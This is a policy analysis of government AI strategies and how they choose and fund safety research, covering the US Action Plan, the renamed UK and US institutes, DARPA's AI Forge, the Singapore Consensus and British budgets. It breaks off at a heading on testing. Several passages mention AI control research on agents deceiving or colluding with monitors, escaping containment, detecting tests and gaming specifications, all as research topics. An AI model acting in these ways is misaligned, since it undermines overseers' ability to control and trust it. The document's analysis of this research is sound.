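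The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, openly aims to win the AI race, but it says more about technical safety research than that year's British framework. The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack.

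Its reason was that military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, so the United States could use AI more fully in defence if researchers solved these problems. This helps explain why "interpretability and control" appeared on the American list of critical technologies a year later. It also suggests that officials had reliability in mind at least as much as the danger of a system escaping human control. Much of the research would be the same for both purposes, but an agency that wants dependable weapons could stop funding it once the weapons are dependable enough.

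The White House wanted the government to test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It reasoned that American models were the most capable, so adversaries might soon have models with the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would lead the testing with the companies that build the models.

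The plan is more ambitious about giving public employees access to language models than about the results. Agencies must ensure, as far as practicable, that all employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models have access to them and suitable training. An agency could comply by providing accounts and training, even if the public noticed no improvement.

Judged by the four requirements, the White House plan's main strength is that it names a lead agency for much of this work. It rarely gives dates or measures. One of the few numbers in its passages on safety is for meetings about AI testing, which CAISI should host at least twice a year. The biosecurity passage has a firmer aim, which an inspector could check. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would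 enforce this instead of relying on promises.

### Japan, South Korea, the European Union and China

**Japan**'s cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan's main aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Making AI more trustworthy is one of its four basic policies, alongside using AI, developing it and adapting society to it. Ministries are supposed to set an example by using AI themselves.

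**South Korea**'s AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a national plan every three years. The act covers support for the industry and public trust in AI, and provides for a safety institute. The government's best-known aim concerns only the country's rank. It wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

**The European Union** sets out its ambitions for AI and its safety rules in different documents. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 and the Apply AI Strategy of that October, the European Commission concentrated on computing power, data, skills and adoption. It encouraged companies and public bodies to consider using AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and to weigh the risks. Most of the safety requirements are in the AI Act, which, unlike the plan and the strategy, places legal duties on the developers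 of the most capable general-purpose models.

**China** has set the clearest numerical targets for AI adoption. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for uptake of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy covers six areas, including public administration. Chinese cyber security bodies address risks in a separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, published a month later, includes loss of human control among those risks. The framework gives provincial officials principles to follow but no comparable target, so they will probably infer that adoption matters more to Beijing than safety.

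### Why two safety institutes changed their names

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

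#### Britain

Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

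Critics doubted this. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, notes that the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also asked the institute to study harms to society, such as the manipulation of public opinion and bias in AI used by transport or emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on such topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, told Meyer that the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports similar worries about a move from safety to national security.

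The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It warns that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities, so using them in defence could itself threaten national security. By contrast, Bhatti argues in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the UK institute should have switched to promoting good uses of AI instead of concentrating further on a narrow set of risks.

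The critics were right about bias, since the government said openly that the institute would not cover it. Other programmes may be a sensible place for that work, but they lack the institute's access to unreleased models. The evidence suggests that the institute did keep studying the possible loss of control over AI, though Meyer thought it no longer seemed to. In his letter, ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute has since run an international project on alignment, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

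Some research on society also continued. The 2026 progress report lists a study by the institute on how AI can persuade people, published in *Science*, and funding to expand work on societal resilience. Some of that research may have begun before the renaming, so it does not prove that the institute would start such a study today. The AI Security Institute describes its remit as "clearer" and "more focused", which fits the evidence better than Kyle's claim that nothing would change.

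#### The United States

Lutnick's reasons were more political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Under his plan, CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour.

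Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, interprets the new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presents the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continues under the new name.

Each view fits part of the evidence. CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the AI Action Plan soon gave it a role in interpretability and control research. But the emphasis on "demonstrable" risks makes it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody has observed yet, even though safety research has the most time to help before a danger appears. CAISI must also guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, so its staff may find a serious flaw in a company's model while their colleagues tell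 other governments that the company needs no further rules.

When a ministry renames an institute, it can avoid some of these arguments by publishing a list of the work that will continue, move or stop. Kyle's letter nearly did this for work on bias, but a fuller list would have immediately answered the question about loss of control.

### When speed and caution conflict

Both governments want people to adopt AI quickly, and both describe safety as a way to speed adoption. In the 2026 progress report, the UK government called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". In the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle similarly described the benefits of AI as dependent on mitigating its risks. The White House listed distrust and unclear standards for managing risk among the reasons large organisations had been slow to use AI.

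Making AI safer often increases its adoption. A hospital is more likely to buy an AI tool it trusts, and good testing can create that trust. This link is weaker when someone other than the buyer suffers the harm, or when the harm appears years later. A company may be satisfied with a model that also helps criminals attack other companies. Customers' trust in that model would then speed up its adoption without making anyone else safer.

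Clifford dealt with the conflict by judging that investing and preparing too little was much riskier than doing too much. He called his plan an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from better computers and more skilled people, and if it continued, Britain would have some influence over the technology. This is a good argument for building data centres and training researchers, but not for a hospital or ministry to use a particular system before anyone has tested it properly. Rapid progress would also make the systems more dangerous, so it is a reason for more safety work as well as more investment.

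Some of the plan's details favour speed. Clifford wanted regulators to publish each year how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, using measures such as how long they took to issue guidance and decide on licences. He did not ask for a similar measure of harms prevented. A regulator that spent six months finding a dangerous fault in a medical device would therefore look worse on these measures than one that quickly approved the device and missed the fault. Clifford also suggested that, if regulators still did too little for innovation, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials overriding a sector's rules.

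In a foreword in January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that Britain should become "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7". This goal is clearer than the 2024 vision, because statisticians could compare adoption across the seven countries. But it has no date, and Britain could meet it by adopting unreliable systems faster than the other six. Kendall also wrote that people need confidence in AI's safety, but she set no target for safety.

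Pilots and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under adapted rules) are a practical compromise because they limit the damage if something goes wrong. Clifford's "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach includes thorough evaluation before officials introduce a tool widely. It would protect the public better if officials set a pass mark for safety before the pilot begins, because after a year's work on a tool they will want to call it a success.

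AI now assists with a third of the chest X-rays in England's National Health Service, and delaying a tool that finds disease earlier would harm patients. A rule that always puts safety first would therefore be as unhelpful as one that always puts speed first. A ministry could instead base its checks on how bad a failure would be and whether staff could reverse it. Departments could try out a meeting-summary tool quickly, but would need independent test results before letting an AI system act inside a power network. If a minister overruled the results, the department would have to publish the reasons.

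Clifford proposed that controls on government purchases of AI increase with the size of the investment, so that officials could get small sums easily. A cheap AI agent with access to sensitive records could therefore face fewer checks than an expensive program for scheduling meetings.

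## Choosing which AI safety research to support

Once a government has decided what it wants from AI safety, it has to choose which research to pay for. A critical technology list gives little guidance, because even a narrow subfield such as "interpretability and control" covers hundreds of possible projects. Officials have tried five ways of choosing: asking what industry will not fund, starting from the most serious threats, seeking agreement among experts, calling for evidence, and mapping gaps in the research they already support.

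### Asking what industry will not fund

In June 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to work on safety and security problems that companies neglect. The White House had asked for such a programme in its AI Action Plan a year earlier.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for universities, explains why public money is needed. Military and intelligence agencies want AI that they can certify, that works with old equipment and that behaves predictably when lives are at stake. Solving these problems brings no immediate profit, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge, the programme's manager, told a conference that "the market will not solve this organically" (*Frontier AI for National Security*, 2026).

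DARPA drew up 15 research challenges in three areas from a January 2026 workshop that brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It promised to update the challenges every six months, and the first revision cut them to nine, according to the programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

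| Area | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges after the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What causes a model's decisions; failures that build up over many steps; automated explanations; the reasoning of AI agents; evaluating AI-generated science | Predicting failures early; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Models that know when to ask for help; records of where components came from; secure containment; intervening while a system runs; tests that predict real performance | Keeping agents within authorised bounds; steering them as goals change; controlling AI that does research |
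| Robustness to attack | Poisoned training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Withstanding attackers who adapt; keeping AI secure and available after a breach |
| Assurance | No separate area | Verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise; keeping the evidence for trusting a system up to date |

Assurance is mostly a new name for existing work, since two of the original challenges already covered evaluating AI-generated science and predicting how systems will perform. But it gives officials a category for testing, which the White House removed as a named subfield from its critical technology list in August. Controlling AI that does research is now a separate challenge. In June, DARPA mentioned it only as one use of secure containment.

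The guide also helps clarify "control", a term the White House left undefined. DARPA uses it for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent, and its containment challenge assumes that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. At least some American officials therefore use the term as safety researchers do.

A Governing Council runs the programme, with DARPA as lead and the National Science Foundation as co-lead. One board of AI companies and another of national security officials advise it. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, universities submit proposals, the council invites some of them to a "Pitch Day", and the winners have 12 months to do the work. The council therefore has to revise its agenda at least once before the first projects finish. Early revisions can respond to changes in AI but not to the programme's own results. Frequent revision suits a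 fast-moving field, but a university that builds a team around one challenge may find that the next round drops it.

Asking companies what they neglect makes sense because they know their own research plans, but they also gain if taxpayers pay for work they would otherwise have done themselves. Their answers also don't show whether a neglected problem matters, so DARPA relied on defence and intelligence agencies to judge that, and those agencies' needs shaped the agenda. For example, DARPA held that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning after release outweigh the risks, and it asked researchers how to secure such systems rather than whether anyone should use them.

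### Starting from the gravest threats

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) first identifies a harm, then chooses research to address it. The government released the institute's research agenda on 6 May 2025, three months after renaming the institute, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda's priorities include AI's use in cyberattacks, human control of AI, the prevention of disruption to society, and AI's influence on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

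The institute had previously concentrated on measuring risks, but the agenda put more weight on reducing them through better safeguards, alignment and control. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* attributes this shift to AI's capabilities growing faster than the methods for keeping them safe. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also repeats ministers' argument that AI must be secure before the public will trust and adopt it.

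A threat such as "losing control of AI" is too broad to give to a researcher, so the institute's alignment team breaks it down. The team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and looks for steps that nobody can yet support. Suppose the argument is that an AI agent cannot do serious damage because a second AI system watches it and stops dangerous actions. That depends on at least three claims:

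- The monitor recognises dangerous actions, including ones it has never seen.
- The agent cannot deceive the monitor or persuade it to cooperate.
- The monitor can act before the damage is done.

Each unsupported claim becomes a research topic. The team tries to restate these topics as problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists can work on them without first becoming experts in AI safety.

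AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, accepts work on either of two questions listed in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to take them. These questions are broad, but they exclude much AI research, including most work on making models more capable.

Starting from threats keeps attention on what matters most, but research may not be able to reduce a grave threat. The choice of threats is also hard for outsiders to check. Whittaker points out in *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published* that the agenda is only a snapshot and that the institute withholds the full details of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Secrecy about why one threat ranks above another is harder to justify, as it was for the weights that DSIT withheld in 2023.

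### Seeking agreement among experts

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The participants, who all took part as individuals, included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several governments' safety institutes.

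Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe how they reached agreement. A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies, institutes and academics. Every participant could comment, in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft over several rounds. The final version sorts research into three groups:

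- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks.
- **Development** covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after its release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth group, societal resilience, which had been a small part of control. This group covers preparing society for the failures and misuse that other safeguards do not prevent, for instance by repairing vulnerable software faster. The paper added it because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

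The 2026 edition is also easier for a ministry to use, because it links research to seven areas of policy. For biological and chemical weapons, the priorities include "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI model improves a would-be attacker's abilities. For loss of control, they include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

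Some harms persist mainly for reasons other than a lack of research. Bengio and colleagues describe the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse images as comparatively mature. Protection lags because companies have not adopted common standards and people can remove the safeguards from some models. A ministry would probably do more to protect children by setting a standard than by funding another detection method.

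Agreement between rival countries is valuable because it identifies research they might share. The participants call such topics "areas of mutual interest" and compare them with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information. Good candidates are topics that give nobody much of a competitive advantage, such as methods for measuring risk.

The weakness of the process is that it does not force anyone to choose between topics. Comments on a draft can show which topics most participants accept, but not which they would give up if money were short. The seven policy areas are unranked and together contain dozens of research topics. A ministry that could fund only five topics would need a further step to choose them. It could, for example, ask the experts to score each topic anonymously, as British officials did with technical capabilities, and publish the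 spread of scores.

The result also depends on the scope of the discussion. The organisers limited it to technical research on general-purpose AI, which leaves out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A transport ministry that took its whole research agenda from Singapore would miss some of the AI most likely to hurt people on its roads.

### Calling for evidence

Officials can also ask anyone with relevant knowledge to send written comments. The United States published a national plan for AI research in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. Before the 2023 update, the government invited public comments and asked agencies to evaluate the existing plan.

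The result was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Officials found the eight strategies from 2019 still broadly valid, kept them all and added a ninth on international cooperation. The fourth strategy is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

Its central question was how much testing is enough before people use a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict or explain. On safety, the council wanted testing methods that would still work as models grew larger, mathematical proofs that a system stays within set limits, and better ways to test an AI system as part of a larger system. On security, it wanted defences against manipulated data, attacks on models and compromised development tools.

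The National Science and Technology Council also mentioned the "existential risk" that artificial general intelligence might pose, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task. It said these long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but covered them in a single paragraph.

An open call for input can bring in problems that officials have overlooked. It is less likely to shorten a list of priorities, because few researchers recommend spending less on their own field. A plan with nine strategies, each covering many topics, can justify almost any reasonable grant application.

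DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) was a narrower call, which gave American universities three weeks to describe their expertise and rank the programme's three areas by interest, with reasons. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses and takes them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme.

The universities' responses to DARPA are weak evidence that its three research areas were the right priorities. The universities were hoping for grants, and DARPA had already chosen the areas, so a respondent who disagreed with all three had no obvious place to say so. The responses do show which universities could do the work, and a topic that nobody is qualified to study will make little progress however much money it gets. DARPA told universities it would not release their submissions to the public, so outsiders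 cannot see how they ranked the areas.

A ministry that wants a call for evidence to influence its choice of topics should issue it before choosing them. It should also ask respondents what to stop funding, and whether they would benefit if the ministry followed their advice.

### Mapping gaps in existing research

Each year the White House tells American agencies which research to favour in their budget requests. Its priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, included several safety topics: the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, their robustness to attack, and better ways to evaluate and measure AI.

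The guidance for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), mentions none of these. Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued it on 21 July 2026. They told agencies to use AI as a tool for scientific discovery and made a central priority of the Genesis Mission, a programme to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They wrote that the mission should not crowd "subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

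This does not stop agencies from funding AI safety. The same guidance favours computer science and research whose benefits are distant, widely shared and hard for a company to capture, which describes much safety research. AI Forge is continuing, and the White House put "interpretability and control" on its critical technology list four weeks later. But an official who wants to fund interpretability from the 2028 budget can no longer cite an explicit request for it in the guidance.

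Kratsios and Vought also asked agencies to make "gap maps". An agency compares the research it funds with the unsolved problems in its field, rather than repeating last year's pattern of spending. It is supposed to work with companies, universities and charities to find unmet needs and duplicated work, then direct money to the "most important and neglected gaps". Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had until 19 October 2026 to submit plans for this and other reforms.

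A gap map for AI safety could start with the topics in the Singapore Consensus. In a hypothetical example, an agency assigns its 40 safety grants to those topics and finds 22 on robustness to attack, 12 on interpretability, 6 on evaluation and none on models that recognise when they are being tested. The empty category might be a serious oversight. It might also mean that a company or another agency already funds the work, that no researcher has a promising idea, or that reviewers keep rejecting good proposals.

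The agency can distinguish between some of these explanations by looking at applications as well as grants. If it received ten strong proposals on the missing topic and funded none, the problem is a lack of money or reviewers' preferences. If it received no proposals, it may need to train researchers first. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed out, as Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to do, would help.

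The map can show gaps only for the problems on the list used to make it, so it will leave out any danger that nobody has yet described. An agency that relied on mapping alone would therefore tend to fill gaps in old research agendas.

### Turning judgements into a ranking

Any of these five methods can leave a ministry with more topics than it can fund. The ministry can compare the topics by scoring each one for consequence (how much harm the research could prevent), neglect (how little others are doing) and tractability (how likely more work is to succeed). In this invented example, each score runs from 1 to 5.

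| | Consequence | Neglect | Tractability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Topic B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 36 |

Topic A is important and promising, but many people already work on it. It ranks above the other topic, 11 to 10, if officials add the scores, but below it, 25 to 36, if they multiply them.

Officials who add the scores assume that strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate, so an extra point for neglect is worth the same whether the topic is vital or trivial. Multiplying the scores instead treats the three qualities as dependent on each other, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. If officials raised A's score for neglect from 1 to 2, its product would double to 50 and it would overtake B. Officials who multiply therefore need to check the lowest scores most carefully.

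The case for multiplying comes from asking what an extra pound would achieve:

extra benefit = value of solving the problem × share solved for each 1% rise in spending × percentage rise in spending

The same grant raises spending by a larger percentage in a more neglected field. For example, solving one problem might be worth £10 billion, and the world might spend £100 million a year on it. If every 1% rise in spending solves 0.1% of the problem, an extra £1 million is worth £10 million. Solving a second, equally tractable problem might be worth only £2 billion, with £5 million a year spent on it. An extra £1 million would then raise spending by 20% and solve 2% of the problem, which is worth £40 million, four times as much as the same money achieves on the larger problem.

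Scores from 1 to 5 are not amounts of money, so the right way to combine them depends on what each point means. If each point stands for an equal step, so that a 4 means twice as much as a 2, officials should multiply. If each point instead stands for a tenfold difference, a 5 for neglect might mean that the world spends £100,000 a year on a topic, and a 4 might mean £1 million. Adding scores on such a scale has the same effect as multiplying the underlying amounts, so officials should add, and Topic A should rank first. A ministry therefore has to define what a point means before it chooses the rule. If it cannot, it should calculate both the sum and the product and discuss any topic whose rank differs between them.

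Neither rule accounts for how topics work together. For example, the Alignment Project's two questions, how to design AI that does not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop AI that does, concern separate lines of defence. If each defence failed one time in five, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together only one time in 25. A ministry that gave all its money to whichever question scored higher would lose that protection.

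### What companies leave for the state

Neglect is often the hardest of the three scores to judge, because companies fund safety research too. Leading AI developers have their own safety teams. Amazon Web Services helps fund Britain's Alignment Project, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. On a smaller scale, the firm Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

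Some safety research also has obvious commercial value. Bengio and colleagues identify doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents, so companies that sell agents have good reason to stop attackers from hijacking them. DARPA itself expects AI Forge's research to speed up industry's use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies have little interest in it.

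The market-failure argument is stronger when officials apply it to one topic at a time, asking who would pay for the harm and who would profit from the research. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Research | A company's reason to pay | What is left for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that resist hijacking | Strong, because customers want it | Common tests, and uses that few customers share, such as handling secret information |
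| Interpretability | Moderate, because it helps a company fix its own models but published results also help rivals | Basic research that everyone can use |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mixed, because a bad result can delay a release | Testers with no stake in the result, and knowledge of secret threats |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | Weak, because the developer cannot control what users do | Most of the work on safeguards that users cannot remove |
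| Resilience to misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Very weak, because strangers suffer the harm | Nearly all of it |

AI Forge's challenges are mostly in the upper half of this table. They can still be worth funding, because a company may do too little research even when it has some reason to do it, and may not publish what it finds. But secure containment for agents needs a better justification than the claim that companies are not interested. Kratsios and Vought already require agencies that want to expand late-stage development to explain why the work would not happen without federal money. Officials could ask for the same explanation for every safety topic that has paying customers.

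Agencies could make the opposite mistake with the 2028 guidance by treating "AI" as one well-funded field and concluding that interpretability needs no help, without finding out how much anyone spends on it. Private capital is abundant in AI as a whole, but most of it pays for more capable models and the computers that run them.

DARPA hopes to make research on its chosen problems less risky, so that companies will invest in it. If it succeeds, public money should go to topics that companies still don't fund. Companies can cut safety research when their plans or finances change, so a ministry that leaves a topic to industry needs to check regularly that companies are still funding it.

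## Funding the research and building knowledge of AI risk inside government

After choosing its safety topics, a ministry has to decide who will do the research. It can set up a state institute, give grants to universities, fund an agency for high-risk research, offer prizes or provide computing time. Britain does all five, though not always for safety. Its institute also tells ministers how dangerous today's AI systems are.

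### What each way of paying suits

A state institute employs its own researchers, who can get security clearance and receive models from companies in confidence. It therefore suits work that depends on secret information, such as checking whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Managers can also move staff to a new problem within days. But ministers can redirect the institute just as easily, and outside scientists cannot check results it keeps secret.

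**University grants** suit basic research that everyone can use, and they train new researchers, but they are slow. Most UKRI project grants run for two to four years, and UKRI commits much of its grant budget years ahead, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025). The delay hardly matters for a mathematical theory of how models learn, but a study of one model's weaknesses would be out of date by the time it was published.

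A **high-risk research agency** backs ideas that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. Britain's is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The National Audit Office notes that ARIA openly expects many of its investments to miss their targets. Its main safety programme, Safeguarded AI, is a bet of this kind. The idea has four steps:

1. Researchers write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will act, such as a power network.
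2. They define the outcomes that nobody should accept, such as a blackout.
3. The AI system produces a plan, along with a proof that the plan keeps the chance of such an outcome below a set limit.
4. A separate, simpler program checks the proof and blocks any plan that lacks a valid one.

Operators could then use an AI system they did not understand, because they would only have to trust the checker and the mathematical model. Building the model is the hard part, because a proof about a power network does not cover events that the researchers left out of the model, and nobody knows how to describe most real settings completely.

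**Prizes** pay only for success. They work best when judges can easily recognise a solution and many teams can afford to try. Suppose a team must spend £150,000 for a 10% chance of winning £1 million. Its expected winnings are £100,000, so it should not enter, even if the public would gain far more from the attempt. Prizes also suit interpretability poorly because researchers disagree about what a full explanation of a model would look like. A prize for breaking a published safeguard would be easier to judge. Britain's best-known AI prize, the £1 million Manchester Prize, is for uses of AI that tackle social problems, not for safety research.

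**Computing time** helps researchers who have good ideas but cannot afford to run large models. It does not pay their salaries, so it works best alongside a grant. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, can offer cloud computing and advice from government researchers as well as money. Officials should also count donated computing separately from cash. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced a government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in "AI model credits" from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies set the prices of their own models, so the credits may cost them much less than £200 million.

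### What Britain spends

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that ministers launched in 2023 with £100 million. It received £66 million for 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in total. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations". The plan cut annual funding by 9% and then held it flat, so inflation would have reduced its real value further.

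The plan changed after a year, when HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would provide the money. If all of it arrives by March 2030, the institute's planned budget for the four years will rise by half. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased the pressure on governments to act.

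The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Much of the money comes from outside the British government. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from other companies, charities, and Canadian and Australian public bodies.

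The UK government said in the same February 2026 announcement that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Stop-start funding is a particular problem in a small field. A professor who expected a summer round may have turned down a promising doctoral student or lost one to a company.

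The AI Security Institute also has smaller programmes. It awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants total at most £4 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with the same limit per project.

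The research councils' spending on safety is harder to estimate. DSIT's *Science & Technology Framework* (2024) lists £110 million from UKRI for 2023 to 2026 under a heading that begins with "responsible and trustworthy AI", but that money also paid for work on cutting emissions and on raising productivity in industries that used little AI. HTN's *Government shares plans for regulatory work around AI* (2024) reports £19 million for 21 "trustworthy AI" projects, but their aim was to increase AI adoption.

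| Money | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The institute's planned budget before October 2026 |
| AISI, extra £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project, over £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Grants paid for by governments, companies and charities |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, £59 million | Announced in 2024, for several years | One research programme |
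| UKRI, £110 million | 2023 to 2026 | Trustworthy AI, and other uses of AI |
| UKRI, over £1.5 billion | To 2029/30 | AI research of every kind |

Adding these figures together would produce a meaningless total. UKRI and ARIA both support the Alignment Project, so some money would be counted twice. The figures also cover different periods, and two of the rows include a lot of work unrelated to safety. ARIA's whole budget of £1.22 billion over four years would be an even worse guide to safety spending, because it covers every field of science, and even its AI spending includes a £50 million laboratory for new computing hardware.

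The last row comes from the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026). The government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives £1.6 billion for what seems to be the same allocation, and calls it UKRI's biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. The institute's money is separate, and over the same four years UKRI planned to spend more than £6 on AI research for every £1 that DSIT had planned for the institute.

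Some of UKRI's £1.5 billion will pay for safety research, so that ratio does not show how much Britain spends on making AI more powerful compared with making it safe. UKRI might struggle to say how much of the money will go to safety. The National Audit Office found that UKRI did not routinely track which strategic areas its research councils planned to fund, and that gaps in its data limited its oversight of about 15% of grants. UKRI could fix this for AI by using a published definition to label each grant as safety research or not when it makes the award.

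### Institutes in other countries

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. That figure excludes the experts other agencies contribute. CAISI chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments, according to NIST (2026). A nuclear weapons expert can therefore help test a model while staying on another agency's payroll.

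NIST lists agreements with three leading AI companies. The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release and let both sides share results in confidence. The companies also waive their terms of service, which normally forbid customers from trying to break a model's safeguards. Besides testing for danger, CAISI aims to spread American AI through the economy and track competition with China, and it tests Chinese models soon after they appear.

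Canada's AI safety institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of its research goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and both bodies support Britain's Alignment Project. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had received S$50 million two years earlier, but that money was for research on digital trust in general, including privacy.

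Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside older public bodies, Japan's in its Information-technology Promotion Agency and South Korea's in a state electronics laboratory. A host can supply offices, computers and staff, so an institute's own budget may understate its resources. In January 2025, India announced a network of universities instead of a single laboratory. The network belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which had an initial budget of about 104 billion rupees. Only about 0.2 billion of that was for "safe and trusted AI", and most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups and skills.

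A ministry comparing its institute with these should count technical staff, computing power and the number of models tested before release, as well as money.

### How governments learn about AI risk

#### Testing

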